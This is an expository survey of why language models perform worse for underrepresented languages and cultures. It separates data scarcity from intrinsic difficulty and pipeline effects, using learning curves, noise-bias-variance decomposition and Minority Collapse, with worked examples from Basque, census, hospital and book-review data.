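# Separating data scarcity from intrinsic difficulty in how models represent underrepresented groups

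## What the question is and the terms it needs

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, serve some groups of people worse than others. They make more mistakes in most languages than in English, handle dialects poorly, get the customs of small cultures wrong, and give answers that fit some populations' values better than others'. The usual explanation is that the models were trained on too little text from or about these groups. That may be right, but the material could also be hard to learn, or engineers could have built the models in a way that suits the larger groups.

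A test of everyday knowledge shows the difficulty. In *SemEval-2026 Task 7*, Ousidhoum, Myung and colleagues (2026) asked language models short questions about daily life in about thirty places, such as when people have dinner and what schoolchildren snack on, and compared the answers with those of local people. GPT-4.1 matched the local answers on 78.6% of the questions about France, asked in French, but on only 46.0% of those about the Basque Country, asked in Basque.

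Three explanations fit this gap of 32.6 points. The model may have seen too little Basque, since the web has far less Basque text than French. The material may also be harder. Basque attaches several suffixes to a word, which gives each noun many written forms, and a custom that varied from valley to valley would be harder to predict than one shared by a whole country. Or the model's design may be at fault. A program called a tokenizer cuts text into pieces before the model reads it, and one fitted mostly to English and French may split Basque words in places that don't match units of meaning. The training objective, which is the score that training pushes the model to improve, can also favor places where nearly everyone does the same thing if it rewards only the most common answer.

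If text is scarce, the remedy is more text. *Latxa* (2024) describes a model made by continuing to train Meta's Llama 2 on Basque. On the trivia questions in *BertaQA* (2024), Latxa did better than Llama 2 on Basque topics and worse on global ones. Training on Basque text therefore improved the model's knowledge of Basque life, but the comparison doesn't show how much of the gap with French it could close. If the material is hard, extra text helps less, and the money may be better spent on a larger model or on a part of the model set aside for the language. If the tokenizer is at fault, engineers need a different one, because the current one will split every new Basque document just as badly.

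A wrong diagnosis can waste years of work. Researchers surveyed in *Building Better* (2024) reported high costs for curating data in less-resourced languages, and often found fluent speakers only through personal contacts. Collecting more data may do little to fix a tokenizer fault, and a new tokenizer will not supply facts missing from the training data.

When asked in English, GPT-4.1 scored 67.4% on France and 53.6% on the Basque Country, so the gap shrank by more than half. This doesn't settle the cause, because all three explanations would predict weak Basque. Part of the gap may also come from the scoring rather than the model. Ousidhoum and colleagues scored answers by exact matching after some clean-up of word endings and accents. When one competing team had people regrade its Persian answers, the score rose by 18 points. A similar undercount in Basque would shrink the gap considerably.

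### Four effects

The scarcity effect is the part of a gap that would disappear if the smaller group had as much training data as the larger one. The structural effect is the part that would remain. A structural effect is an intrinsic difficulty if it comes from the material itself, such as a grammar or a set of norms that is harder to predict. It is a pipeline effect if it comes from how engineers built the model (the text encoding, the tokenizer, the training objective).

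Suppose a twin of GPT-4.1, trained on as much Basque as French, matched 70% of the Basque answers. The scarcity effect would then be 24 points and the structural effect 8.6. If a better tokenizer lifted the twin to 75%, five of the 8.6 points would be a pipeline effect, and the other 3.6 would count as intrinsic difficulty, at least until someone found another design that reduced them. In practice, intrinsic difficulty is whatever remains after every pipeline anyone has tried, so an estimate of it is best read as an upper limit. Learning curves, which plot error against the amount of training data, turn the subtraction into a formula. What counts as "as much" Basque as French also depends on the unit, since some languages need more bytes than others to express the same content.

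Difficulty here means difficulty for a program that learns from text. Children reliably learn whatever language surrounds them, and *The Roots of Performance Disparity in Multilingual Language Models* (Shani, Reif and colleagues, 2026) finds no universal ranking of hard languages among human learners. The survey concludes that performance gaps between languages rarely reflect intrinsic difficulty and mostly come from tokenizers, encodings, uneven data and competition between languages inside one model. Uneven data is part of the scarcity effect, although the survey classes it as a design choice. The survey's evidence comes largely from pretrained models and standard test sets, which may leave out the smallest languages, and it covers languages rather than cultural knowledge or values.

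### How a language model is made

Developers begin by gathering text from across the internet, then clean, filter and deduplicate it. They also build the tokenizer, often by starting from single bytes and repeatedly merging the most frequent pair of neighbouring pieces in a sample of text until the list of pieces, called tokens, reaches a set size. Common English words end up as single tokens. Words of a rarer language tend to stay in fragments because their letter sequences were seldom frequent enough in the sample to be merged.

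The next step is pretraining, in which the model receives a sequence of tokens and assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. An algorithm compares this prediction with the token that actually followed and adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that set the strength of its internal connections, to make that token more probable. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) say in *International AI Safety Report 2026* that this process uses billions or trillions of examples and takes weeks or months. It produces a base model, which continues text but does not yet behave like an assistant. Preference training then adjusts the base model to produce answers that people prefer, or that a reward model (a second model, trained on human comparisons) predicts they will prefer. The best-known form is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF.

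The standard measure of how poorly a model predicts text is perplexity. For a text of N tokens it is

perplexity = exp( −(1/N) × Σ log p(token | earlier tokens) ),

and a perplexity of 16 means the model is on average as unsure as if it were choosing among 16 equally likely tokens. Lower is better. The figure is per token, however, and this makes it treacherous between languages. Take a sentence to which a model gives a total probability of 1 in 2⁴⁰. If the tokenizer cuts the sentence into 10 tokens, the perplexity is 2⁴, or 16. If it cuts the same sentence into 20 tokens and the total probability stays the same, the perplexity is 2², or 4. The model has predicted the sentence exactly as well in both cases.

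To make a prediction, the model turns each token into a long list of numbers, which each layer updates based on the preceding tokens. A representation is a pattern in these numbers that stands for a word, a fact, a group or a value. Researchers can read representations with simple classifiers, or alter them and see how the output changes. A group can therefore fare badly in a model's answers, in its representations, or in both.

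### Why correlations cannot decide

Models perform better in languages with more text, but this alone doesn't show that scarcity is the cause. *The Masked Advantage* (Zhang, Fei and colleagues, 2026) tested about 80 models in 13 languages. On questions with no cultural content, the penalty for asking in the local language instead of English shrank as the language's resource level rose (a correlation of 0.84 across languages). This looks like a scarcity effect, but an encoding fault would produce much the same correlation, because the two languages at the lowest level were Telugu and Nepali. Their scripts take three bytes per character where English takes one, and often need several characters for what a reader sees as a single letter. Chinese and Japanese characters also mostly take three bytes, yet these languages are at the top resource level, which suggests that script alone doesn't explain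 the result. However, each Chinese character carries more content than a letter does, so the comparison is imperfect. Thirteen languages are too few to separate these explanations.

Word structure causes the same problem. Shani and colleagues recount an early comparison of 21 languages in which models predicted text less well in languages with richer inflection. Later studies that controlled for tokenization or for the effective amount of text found that inflection was a much weaker predictor of performance. In some languages, the same content also reaches the model in several written forms, because writers of Arabic and Hebrew may leave out vowel marks and many South Asians write their languages in Latin letters as well as in the native script.

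The quantity, quality and topic of training text do not always vary together. Maltese makes up only 0.003% of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that developers use for training, yet according to *M-GATE* (2026), a multilingual benchmark, European Union investment has given it high-quality translated text. A model could learn decent Maltese grammar from such text but little about what Maltese families eat. *BLEnD* (2024), the forerunner of the test with the Basque questions, notes that sources like Wikipedia often leave out everyday knowledge. But small groups tend to differ from large ones in all these respects at once, and statistical controls cannot separate factors that hardly ever occur apart, so separating them requires a comparison that changes one factor and holds the others fixed.

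### Three kinds of failure

A model can answer wrongly because it lacks the knowledge, has the knowledge but does not use it, or ranks the knowledge below something else. Accuracy scores do not distinguish between these causes.

*Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) used 2,150 facts from Wikipedia to separate knowledge that models lack from knowledge they fail to use. It counted a fact as stored if a model could supply it when given the original passage up to that point, and as known if the model could also answer four differently worded questions about it. The strongest models, GPT-5 and Gemini 3, had stored 95–98% of the facts. Gemini 3 Pro had stored 94.5% of facts from little-read pages and 99.5% of those from popular ones. The gap was wider in direct recall, where the model recalled 63.3% of the stored rare facts and 84.6% of the stored popular ones.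 If page views are a fair stand-in for frequency in training text, rarity in these models mostly shows up as failed recall. Letting models reason before answering recovered 40–65% of the stored facts they had failed to recall directly, without new data. Wikipedia facts are well documented, so the high storage figures may not carry over to less documented topics such as Basque snacks.

A small cue can sometimes bring out knowledge that a model has not used. Veselovsky, Argın and colleagues (2025), in *Localized Cultural Knowledge is Conserved and Controllable in Large Language Models*, asked GPT-4o in Japanese what colour pumpkins are, and it answered orange. When they asked about pumpkins in Japan, it correctly answered green. Whether a model uses its knowledge also depends on the task. The models in *TALES* (2025) answered 77% of questions about Indian culture correctly in English, but misrepresented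 the same knowledge when they wrote stories.

A right answer ranks low when a model ranks other answers above it. *Are LLMs Really Not Knowledgeable?* (2024) found that Llama-3-8B ranked the right answer first for 17.2% of questions on one dataset, but among its top five for 57.9%. The answer ranked above the right one is often American. In *Location Not Found*, Mor-Lan, Goldman and colleagues (2026) asked 32 models questions such as what the emergency number is, in languages other than English and without naming a country. The American answer appeared in 50% of responses, compared with the 26% that coincidence would account for, since some countries share the American answer (Indonesia's drinking age is also 21, for instance). When the American answer appeared, it was more often alongside the local answer than in place of it.

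An answer can also rank high inside the model and low in its output. *Inside-Out* (Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues, 2025) trained a classifier on the representations of three smaller models to score candidate answers. For 9% of the questions, the classifier scored the right answer above every wrong one, although the model had not produced that answer once in 1,000 attempts. Unused and low-ranked knowledge are not sharply distinct, since a model always works by ranking tokens. A practical test is whether the right answer appears under a different prompt or is already further down the same list.

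On multiple-choice questions in English, GPT-4.1 scored 93.2% for the Basque Country and 97.4% for France. This is weak evidence that it can usually recognise the Basque answer, because the wrong options came from other regions and a model could eliminate those that looked foreign. In *Do Language Models Understand Igbo Culture?*, Uzor, Lemofouet and colleagues (2026) also warn that pattern-matching can be mistaken for understanding in this format.

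Zhang and colleagues argue more carefully that weak language skill hides knowledge. For Telugu and Nepali, asking in the local language instead of English lowered models' estimated ability by 1.22 points (on a log-odds scale) on culturally neutral questions but only 0.27 on local ones. They interpret the 0.95-point difference as an advantage in reaching local knowledge through the local language, and found such an advantage in 98% of model-language combinations. However, the neutral questions were translated from English and the local questions into English. Native speakers checked the English versions, but any loss in translation would still produce an apparent advantage of this kind.

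### What "underrepresented" counts

A group may have few people, speakers, documents or annotators (the people who write and judge examples for training and testing), and these counts differ widely. Tagalog has roughly 80 million speakers but makes up 0.010% of Common Crawl, according to *M-GATE*, because the Philippine internet is mostly in English. Czech has about an eighth as many speakers but makes up 1.15%. *How Hyper-Datafication Impacts the Sustainability Costs in Frontier AI* (2026) reports that Arabic has 4.1% of the world's speakers and 0.7% of web pages, while Japanese has 1.5% of speakers and 5.6% of pages. *Invisible Languages of the LLM Universe* (2025) estimates that some 2,000 languages are in vigorous use but almost absent online.

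The label "low-resource" blurs the distinction between data scarcity and intrinsic difficulty. *Endangered Languages are not Low-Resourced!* (2021) criticizes researchers for applying it even to Chinese and Arabic. *Contextualising Levels of Language Resourcedness that affect NLP tasks* (2023) argues for "low-resourced" instead, because a shortage of resources has outside causes and can end, rather than being a property of the language. Scarcity should be kept apart from intrinsic difficulty for the same reason.

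The amount of text about a people can differ from the amount in their language, because others write about a nation in their own languages. The models in *Do You Know About My Nation?* (2025) did better in Western languages than in others, but were often more accurate about China, India and Japan than about Germany or Spain. The number of annotators from a group can differ from both amounts. Ousidhoum and colleagues could hire French and Japanese speakers through Prolific, an online platform for paid study participants, but had to recruit speakers of low-resource languages directly. The annotator count matters most for preference training, since a group with plenty of text can still have almost nobody among the people whose judgements shape the model.

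## Error decomposition and learning curves

Statisticians divide a model's error into parts with different causes. Chen, Johansson and Sontag (2018), in *Why Is My Classifier Discriminatory?*, applied this division to groups of people, which splits the gap in error between two groups into a sum of gaps, one for each part. Extra data reliably shrinks only one of these. Their experiments used simple models to predict incomes, deaths and book ratings, but later researchers have fitted the same kind of learning curve to language models.

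### Noise, bias and variance

Suppose a model has to predict when a Basque family eats dinner, given only the town where the family lives. Its developers train it many times, each time on a new random sample of 1,000 families. The predictions differ somewhat from run to run, and their average is called the main prediction. The best possible prediction is the one that somebody with complete records would make if told only the town.

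Noise is the error that remains even in the best possible prediction, because families in one town eat at different times. Bias is the error that arises because the main prediction differs from the best possible one. This would happen if the model could only draw a straight line from the coast to the mountains, while people in between in fact ate latest. Variance is the error that arises because single runs land away from the main prediction, each having seen a different thousand families. With squared error as the measure, Chen and colleagues show that

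group error = noise + bias + variance,

where each term is an average over the group's members. The gap between two groups is then the difference in noise, plus the difference in bias, plus the difference in variance.

More data lowers the variance because large samples resemble each other more closely than small ones. It cannot lower the noise, which depends only on how families behave and which information the model receives. It also cannot remove the bias of a model that can only fit straight lines, since the fit stays straight however many families are added. Some methods become more flexible with more data, as when decision trees grow new branches, so they lose some of their bias too. The bias that matters for a gap is the part that no amount of data removes.

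The error terms don't simply add up when each answer is scored only as right or wrong. On a yes-or-no question where the main prediction is wrong, any run that differs from it is right, so variance lowers the error. More data can then raise the error by reducing variance, because the model is wrong every time instead of most of the time.

These terms roughly match the effects defined earlier. A scarcity effect is mainly a difference in variance that comes from sample size. Lasting bias from the model's design is a pipeline effect, and a difference in noise is the clearest case of intrinsic difficulty. But variance can also differ at equal sample sizes if one group's members are more varied than the other's, and that part is structural. Noise also depends on the inputs, so adding each family's working hours to them would lower it. Mor-Lan and colleagues' question about emergency numbers has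 this kind of noise, because even a model with every country's number could not determine for certain which one the user wanted.

### Why unequal noise rules out equal errors

Chen and colleagues prove that if two groups differ in noise, a model can have the same expected error on both only if it receives new information or does worse than the best possible predictor. The best possible predictor has no bias or variance, so the gap between its errors on the two groups equals the difference in noise. Without new information, closing that gap requires adding bias or variance for the group with less noise.

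If noise is 0.05 for the majority and 0.08 for the minority, a developer can equalize the error rates only by raising the majority's error at least 0.03 above its noise level, which helps nobody in the minority. The useful remedy is to measure a new variable that makes the minority's outcomes more predictable.

Equalizing errors across groups can do harm even when noise does not cause the gap between them. In *Leveling Down in Computer Vision*, Zietlow, Lohaus and colleagues (2022) tested methods meant to even out the accuracy of image classifiers across groups, and found that many of them lowered accuracy for every group, including the worst-off. These classifiers fit their training images almost perfectly, so their bias is close to zero, and a rule that demands equal errors on those images has almost nothing to correct. If noise is also zero, as Zietlow and colleagues assume, variance must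 explain nearly the whole gap.

The noise is zero there only because most image collections keep a single label per picture. If annotators disagreed more often about pictures of one group, the single label would hide that disagreement, which would instead appear as errors on new pictures. Those errors would look like variance, and so like a shortage of data. The same could happen with questions about customs if the answer key keeps one answer per country.

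### The learning curve of a group

Nobody can observe the three terms directly, but the way error falls with data gives some evidence about them. Chen and colleagues assume that, beyond some minimum sample size, each group's error follows

error(n) = a·n^(−b) + d,

where n is the number of training examples from the group. The number a sets how much removable error there is, and b sets how fast it goes. With b = 0.5, four times the data halves the removable part. The error floor d is what remains as n grows without limit. Curves of this shape describe many kinds of model well, including deep neural networks.

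The floor mixes noise with lasting bias, and a curve over n alone cannot separate them. Researchers who study language models go a step further by varying the size of the model as well. Longpre, Kudugunta and colleagues (2025), in *ATLAS*, build on the standard form

loss(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β,

where N is the number of weights in the model and D the number of training tokens. If D grows without limit while N stays fixed, the loss approaches E + A/N^α. The second of these pieces is bias that a larger model would remove. E is then closer to pure noise, but it still includes whatever neither size nor data would fix, such as a bad tokenizer.

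Researchers can also study bias without knowing the noise. If two models predict the same material, the noise is the same for both, so subtracting one model's error from the other's cancels it. Chen and colleagues use this to compare types of model, and the same subtraction would work for two tokenizers. Resampling the training data gives an estimate of the variance, so a researcher can learn how much a design choice adds to each group's error.

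A hypothetical example shows how to read the error gap between two groups from their learning curves. The majority's error is 0.05 + 10·n^(−0.5), with n = 1,000,000 examples, and the minority's is 0.08 + 10·n^(−0.5), with n = 10,000.

- The majority's error is 0.05 + 0.01 = 0.06.
- The minority's error is 0.08 + 0.10 = 0.18, so the gap is 0.12.
- With 1,000,000 examples the minority's error would be 0.08 + 0.01 = 0.09.

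The scarcity effect is therefore 0.18 − 0.09 = 0.09, and the structural effect is the difference between the floors, 0.03. Collecting more minority data would close three quarters of the gap. But no amount of it would bring the minority's error down to the majority's 0.06, because the minority's floor is 0.08.

### Incomes, deaths and book reviews

Chen and colleagues tried the method on three datasets. One holds census records of 32,561 people, which a model used to predict who earned more than $50,000 a year. A false negative is a high earner whom the model classifies as a low earner. The gap between women and men in the false negative rate fell by 40% as the training set grew from 1,000 to 10,000 people. Extrapolating the fitted curves to unlimited data gives a gap of about 0.04 in the false negative rate and about 0.08 in the false positive rate.

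On the full dataset, the model missed 44.8% of high-earning women and 38.8% of high-earning men, a gap of 6 percentage points. It wrongly marked 11.1% of low-earning men and 3.3% of low-earning women as high earners, a gap of 7.8 points. More data of the same kind might remove about a third of the gap in false negatives and none of the gap in false positives. The estimate of a third is rough because the margin of error on the women's false negative rate alone is 6.4 points.

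Women made up a third of the dataset, yet the model made fewer mistakes on them overall. One method estimated the noise at 10–19% for men and 4–7% for women. Much of this difference probably reflects how rare high incomes were among the women. About 10% of them earned over $50,000, against 30% of the men, so a model that always predicted an income of $50,000 or less would be right about 90% of the women.

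Recording more variables, rather than collecting more examples, may reduce some of the remaining gap. Among managers and executives, the model missed 41.2% of high-earning women but only 15.7% of high-earning men. In all other jobs the rates were much closer, at 54.3% for women and 46.1% for men. Chen and colleagues suggest that the recorded variables explain managers' pay better for men than for women. If so, finer job categories could help.

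The hospital data support the same conclusion. A model used notes on 25,879 intensive-care patients to predict who would die in hospital. White patients made up 71% of the sample, but the model's predictions were best for Hispanic patients, who made up about 3%, and worst for the mixed category "Other". Death rates don't explain this, since Hispanic and Black patients died at similar rates (10.3% and 10.9%) but the model's error rates for them were very different. Some of the gaps narrowed with more data. Among cancer patients, however, error rates ranged from 12% to 30% across groups, and Chen and colleagues estimated that more notes would not help. They recommended adding laboratory results and fuller medical histories.

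The book reviews provide the strongest evidence that scarce data can cause a gap in error between groups. A model predicted star ratings from the text of 13,244 reviews, of which only 18% were of books by women. Its squared error was 0.224 for books by men and 0.358 for books by women. Adding reviews in the same proportions lowered both errors, but the difference remained. When Chen and colleagues held the number of reviews of men's books at 1,939 and added reviews of women's books until the numbers were equal, the error on women's books fell well below the error on men's. Collecting more reviews of women's books might therefore remove the gap.

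The fitted floors, 0.0011 for men and 0.0013 for women, are consistent with this but hard to believe. They would mean that the words of a review determine its rating almost perfectly, yet the observed errors were about 200 times higher than these floors. The experiment with added reviews is much better evidence than the extrapolation.

### Where to match the groups

In the made-up case above, the two curves differed only in their floors, so the structural effect was 0.03 at any equal sample size. Real curves can also fall at different speeds. If the majority's curve stays at 0.05 + 10·n^(−0.5) and the minority's becomes 0.05 + n^(−0.25), both groups have the same floor.

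| Examples from each group | Majority error | Minority error | Minority minus majority |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.366 | 0.228 | −0.138 |
| 10,000 | 0.150 | 0.150 | 0 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.060 | 0.082 | 0.022 |
| 100,000,000 | 0.051 | 0.060 | 0.009 |

If the majority has 1,000,000 examples and the minority 10,000, the gap in error is 0.150 − 0.060 = 0.09. A researcher who cuts the majority to 10,000 examples finds equal error in both groups and concludes that scarcity accounts for the whole gap. One who can raise the minority to 1,000,000 finds that about 0.022 remains, so scarcity accounts for only 0.068. With 1,000 examples each, the minority looks easier. All of these measurements would be correct, and they differ only because the researchers matched the groups at different sizes.

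The scarcity effect is defined at the larger group's amount of data, so here it is 0.068. Researchers can usually match groups only at the smaller group's size, because the extra minority data doesn't exist. Most equal-data comparisons of languages have this limitation. A tie at a small size is therefore weak evidence of a tie at a large one. Even when two groups have the same error floor, the minority may need far more data to match the majority's error. The minority in the table would need 100,000,000 examples, a hundred times what the majority has, to reach the majority's current error of 0.06.

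Chen and colleagues show that two curves of this form can cross at most twice. If the curves differ in both their floors and how fast they fall, one group could have higher error than the other in small samples, lower error in medium ones and higher error again in large ones.

The error curves of two groups can cross in language models. *Relative Scaling Laws for LLMs* (Held, Hall and colleagues, 2025) trained 255 models with increasing amounts of computation and measured how well they predicted written English from different countries. The error gap with American English, as a percentage of the error on American English, shrank for Canada, stayed roughly flat for Singapore and widened for Nigeria and Sri Lanka. In models trained on one of the three text collections, Singaporean English started out worse than Nigerian English but overtook it as computation grew. Across ten countries, the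 gap tended to shrink more, or widen less, where more English speakers had been online when linguists collected the test samples (correlations of 0.82 to 0.84).

These curves plot error against computation, which increases with both model size and the amount of text, so they don't isolate the effect of either group's data. When Held and colleagues increased only the text, the relative gaps hardly changed; the changes came from larger models. The formula they fit also has no floor, meaning a level of error that remains however much computation is added. If each variety has its own floor, the ratio between two varieties' errors will eventually settle at the ratio of their floors, so a gap that is widening now need not keep widening.

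### Groups that share a model

So far each group's error has depended only on its own data. That holds if every group has a separate model, but usually they share one. Rolf, Worledge and colleagues (2021), in *Representation Matters*, add a term for this:

error = σ²·n_g^(−p) + τ²·n^(−q) + δ,

where n_g counts the group's own examples, n counts everyone's, and δ is the floor. Suppose that income rises with schooling at the same rate in two groups, but from a different starting point. Data from both groups help to estimate the rate, while only a group's own data can fix its starting point. The shared part of the problem belongs to the second term and the group's own part to the first.

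When both groups share a model, "as much data as the larger group" is ambiguous. A developer can add minority examples, which raises the total sample size n and may help everyone, or replace majority examples with minority ones, which leaves n unchanged and may hurt the majority. The two procedures can give different scarcity effects for the same pair of groups.

The formula also implies that, if groups differ only in size, the split of a fixed budget that minimizes average error over the whole population gives small groups more than their proportional share. With p = 0.5, a group that makes up 10% of the population should supply about 19% of the training data. Proportional sampling is then a poor choice even for someone who cares only about the average. But the speeds often differed between groups when Rolf and colleagues fitted real data, so the exact percentage shouldn't be taken as a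 rule.

Data from other groups can also worsen a model's results for a group, which the formula does not allow for. Rolf and colleagues trained a model to recognise skin cancer on 16,965 images from several studies. One study supplied 7,401 of the images, all of harmless lesions. Leaving that study out improved results on the other studies, and the chance that the model ranked a malignant image above a harmless one rose from 89.0% to 90.5%.

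For languages, the size of such effects is disputed. He, Benhaim and colleagues, in *Scaling Laws for Multilingual Language Models*, argue that a language family's loss depends only on its own share of the training text, while Longpre and colleagues found that languages trained together can help or interfere with each other. Competition for space in the model can also be mistaken for scarcity. Dag, Srivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Multilingual Mixture-of-Experts*, raised the number of languages in a model from 12 to 200 while keeping the amount of text per language the same. Loss on the original 12 rose. In a model with 32 experts (sub-networks, of which only one processes each token), the increase was 83% smaller. This is a pipeline effect, so a developer who responded by collecting more text would be treating the wrong cause.

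*When does Subgroup Balance Matter?* (2025) argues that underrepresented groups do not always gain from more data. It proposes that the gain depends on how separable the groups are in the model's representations, and reports that this matches the results across several datasets and models.

### Why floors are hard to estimate

Splitting a gap requires the curves at sample sizes that the smaller group has never reached, and small samples provide little information about the floor. For example, the minority curve from the first made-up case, 0.08 + 10·n^(−0.5), stays within about 0.01 of 4.23·n^(−0.343), which has no floor, between 1,000 and 10,000 examples. Ordinary variation between training runs could easily hide a difference that small. At 1,000,000 examples, the two curves give errors of 0.09 and 0.037, while the majority's error is 0.06. If the first curve is right, a quarter of the gap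 with the majority is structural, but if the second is right, the minority would have a lower error than the majority at that size.

Chen and colleagues set the noise themselves in artificial data and found it hard to recover accurately by extending the curves from smaller samples. Fits to real data are no more reliable. In a larger set of book reviews, Rolf and colleagues estimated a floor of 0.41 stars for history books and nearly zero for fantasy, where the standard error was 0.72. The fit had moved fantasy's floor into the term for the genre's own data. That term had an exponent of 0.02, so halving it would take about 10¹⁵ times as many reviews. The near-zero estimate therefore doesn't show that fantasy could become perfectly predictable. Rolf and colleagues warn that many combinations of values fit the same data, and advise against reading much into any one of them.

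The same trade-off between floor and speed probably explains some odd results for languages. Longpre and colleagues fitted separate curves for six languages and obtained a floor of 0.67 for English and 0.00 for Swahili. They describe the floor as the unpredictability of natural text, which would make Swahili perfectly predictable. But the Swahili curve also had the smallest exponent, 0.26 against 0.41 for English, as happens when a floor is fitted as slow progress. The English floor rose to 0.83 with a multilingual tokenizer and fell to zero in a model trained on many languages, so it cannot be the intrinsic difficulty of English.

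Rolf and colleagues tested how such uncertainty affects decisions about data collection. They drew a pilot sample of 2,500 reviews from each of two genres, fitted the curves, and calculated how to divide a larger collection between the genres to minimize error on the worse-predicted one. They did this with ten different pilot samples. For a new collection of 5,000 reviews, the recommended share for one genre ranged from almost nothing to 4%. For 40,000 reviews, it ranged from almost nothing to 82%. A pilot can therefore guide the next round of collection if that round is about the same size as the pilot, but not if it is eight times as large.

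Developers often train a model on a small group's text many times over, which also makes learning curves harder to interpret. Longpre and colleagues had 770 million tokens of Swahili and 2.8 trillion of English. A model learns less from a second pass over the same text than from new text, so a curve that counts every pass as new data overstates how much Swahili the model has seen. Dag and colleagues fitted curves for 200 languages, each with its own floor, and used them to predict the losses of a larger model trained for longer. The typical prediction error was 0.32 when repeated text counted in full and 0.17 when it counted for less. Without this correction, the predictions were worst for the languages whose text was repeated most.

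## What rarity and complexity do inside a network

Learning curves do not show what changes inside a model, so researchers have trained small networks in which they could set how rare or complex something was. They have also compared language models' representations of facts with how often those facts occur in the training text. Rarity and complexity both tend to weaken representations, but a weak representation can still work perfectly, so it is poor evidence that a model neglects a group.

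### Minority Collapse

All the layers of an image classifier except the last turn an image into a feature vector, h, which is a list of numbers. The last layer holds a vector, w, for each class and multiplies it with h to get that class's score. The higher the score, the more probable the class. Two classes with the same w get the same score for every image, so the network cannot tell them apart.

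Fang, He and colleagues (2021), in *Exploring Deep Neural Networks via Layer-Peeled Model*, studied what happens to the vectors of rare classes. Real networks are too complicated to analyse exactly, so they simplified the problem in three steps:

1. Remove every layer except the last, and let each training image have any feature vector at all, as if the missing layers were powerful enough to produce it.
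2. Limit the average squared length of the class vectors and that of the feature vectors. These limits stand in for weight decay, a penalty on large weights that engineers commonly add to training.
3. Find the vectors that give the lowest average loss over the training images.

If every class has the same number of images, the class vectors spread out as evenly as possible. With ten classes, each pair is about 96° apart. If some classes have R times as many images as the others, they dominate the loss, because it is an average over images. The best solution then has wider angles between the common classes and narrower angles between the rare ones. When R reaches a finite threshold, the vectors of the rare classes become identical, and the network gives all the rare classes equal probabilities, whatever the image shows. Fang and colleagues call this Minority Collapse. They found the threshold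 by solving the simplified problem numerically, and proved collapse only in the limit as R grows without bound.

They then trained real VGG and ResNet networks on photographs and on pictures of clothing. Each dataset had ten classes, of which three, five or seven were common. The rare classes' vectors merged once R was large enough, and in a VGG network this happened very near the predicted ratio. But in a ResNet with seven common classes, the vectors merged only when R reached 3,000 for clothing and 5,000 for photographs, which left just two images in each rare clothing class and one in each rare photograph class.

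A second experiment kept the rare classes at five or six images each and varied the common classes from the same number to 1,000 times as many. Accuracy on the rare classes fell, in some cases below the 10% that guessing would give, because the network mistook many of their images for common classes. Merged vectors may not explain the whole drop, since a network trained almost entirely on common classes will also tend to predict them for ambiguous images. Either way, extra data from other groups made a group's results worse, as it did with the skin cancer images of Rolf and colleagues.

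A popular remedy is oversampling, or training on several copies of each rare image. In the simplified problem, ten copies of an image have the same effect as ten different images, so copying rare images until the classes are equal in size restores the even spread of vectors. In the real networks, oversampling also pushed the rare classes' vectors apart. With R at 1,000, it raised a VGG network's accuracy on five rare clothing classes from 20.3% to 57.2%. Copies add no new information, so the original rare images already contained enough for much better accuracy. For a ResNet with three rare classes, though, accuracy rose only from 5.5% to 8.1%. Making the classes equal in size, with 1,000 copies of each rare image, never gave the best accuracy, perhaps because the networks memorized the few repeated images.

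### Ratios, amounts and weight decay

Hong and Ling (2023), in *Neural Collapse for Unconstrained Feature Model under Cross-entropy Loss with Imbalanced Data*, derived the exact threshold for a closely related problem, in which penalties replace the limits on length. The rare classes merge when

λ·N > √n,

where λ is the strength of the penalty, N the total number of training images and n the number in each rare class. With five classes of 500 images and five of 100, N is 3,000, so collapse should begin at λ = 10/3,000, or 0.0033. It did so in a real ResNet. With λ at 0.005, rare classes of 100 images merged once the common ones had about 300. Under a strong enough penalty, then, a ratio of three to one is sufficient.

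The threshold depends on the amount of data as well as the ratio. If every class grows a hundredfold and engineers keep the total penalty λ·N the same, the rare classes move away from collapse. Hong and Ling prove that the effect of the imbalance then fades, though only at a rate of 1/log N. If engineers keep λ the same instead, λ·N grows a hundredfold and √n only tenfold, so extra data at the same ratio makes collapse more likely. The ratio alone is therefore a poor guide to whether a class will collapse. The data of Longpre and colleagues had about 3,600 times as much English as Swahili, which is within the range where the ResNets collapsed, but the Swahili text contained far more than a handful of examples.

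*Imbalance Trouble* (Thrampoulidis, Kini and colleagues, 2022) raises the main objection, proving that Minority Collapse does not happen with a small penalty and a finite ratio. A collapsed network must also misclassify some of its rare training images, whereas many modern classifiers fit their training images perfectly. In the paper's analysis, the rare classes keep separate vectors, with lengths and angles that differ from those of the common classes. Real networks approached this arrangement, but less closely as the imbalance grew. Fang and colleagues had already noted that weak weight decay does not fully prevent collapse, because the ratio can be arbitrarily large. The two positions are compatible, since the ratio at which collapse begins depends on the penalty.

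This makes Minority Collapse hard to assign to a single cause. It disappears when the amounts of data are equal, so by definition it belongs to the scarcity effect, but weaker weight decay can also prevent it without new images. A gap can therefore be a scarcity effect and still have an easier remedy than collecting data. *Optimal Representations for Generalized Contrastive Learning with Imbalanced Datasets* (2026) proves that, past a threshold, collapse also occurs in contrastive learning, which trains a network to place similar examples close together.

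### Rare tokens in language models

The last layer of a language model also holds a vector for each class, but the classes are tokens. *Linguistic Collapse* (2024) measured hundreds of language models and found that their representations move towards the tidy geometry of image classifiers as the models grow and train for longer, but remain far from it. In a collapsed image classifier, all images of one class have the same feature vector. Abrahao (2026), in *Neural Collapse Is Forbidden*, found that in 13 of 14 language models, 79–91% of the variation in representations was between different contexts for the same next token, and only 4–12% was between broad categories of token. Abrahao argues that the models need this variation because the choice of token depends on context. Thresholds from image classifiers therefore cannot be applied directly to languages.

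Rare tokens are at a disadvantage for a related reason. Whenever a model trains on a token, the standard loss pulls that token's vector towards the current context and pushes every other token's vector away. A rare token receives far fewer pulls than a common one, and between them the loss pushes its vector away from thousands of unrelated contexts.

*Stop Jostling* (Turumtaev, 2026) tested how much damage these pushes do, using a tiny model that read Shakespeare one character at a time. In 2% of the sentences, Turumtaev replaced each character with a copy that had its own token, which created a rare language identical in structure to the common one. The model predicted the next character correctly 51.9% of the time in the common language and 31.5% in the rare one. Turumtaev then changed the loss so that it no longer pushed away tokens that already had a very low probability, and stored each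 token's vector separately so that the optimizer would not change it when there was nothing to learn. Accuracy rose to 48.7% in the rare language and was 52.7% in the common one.

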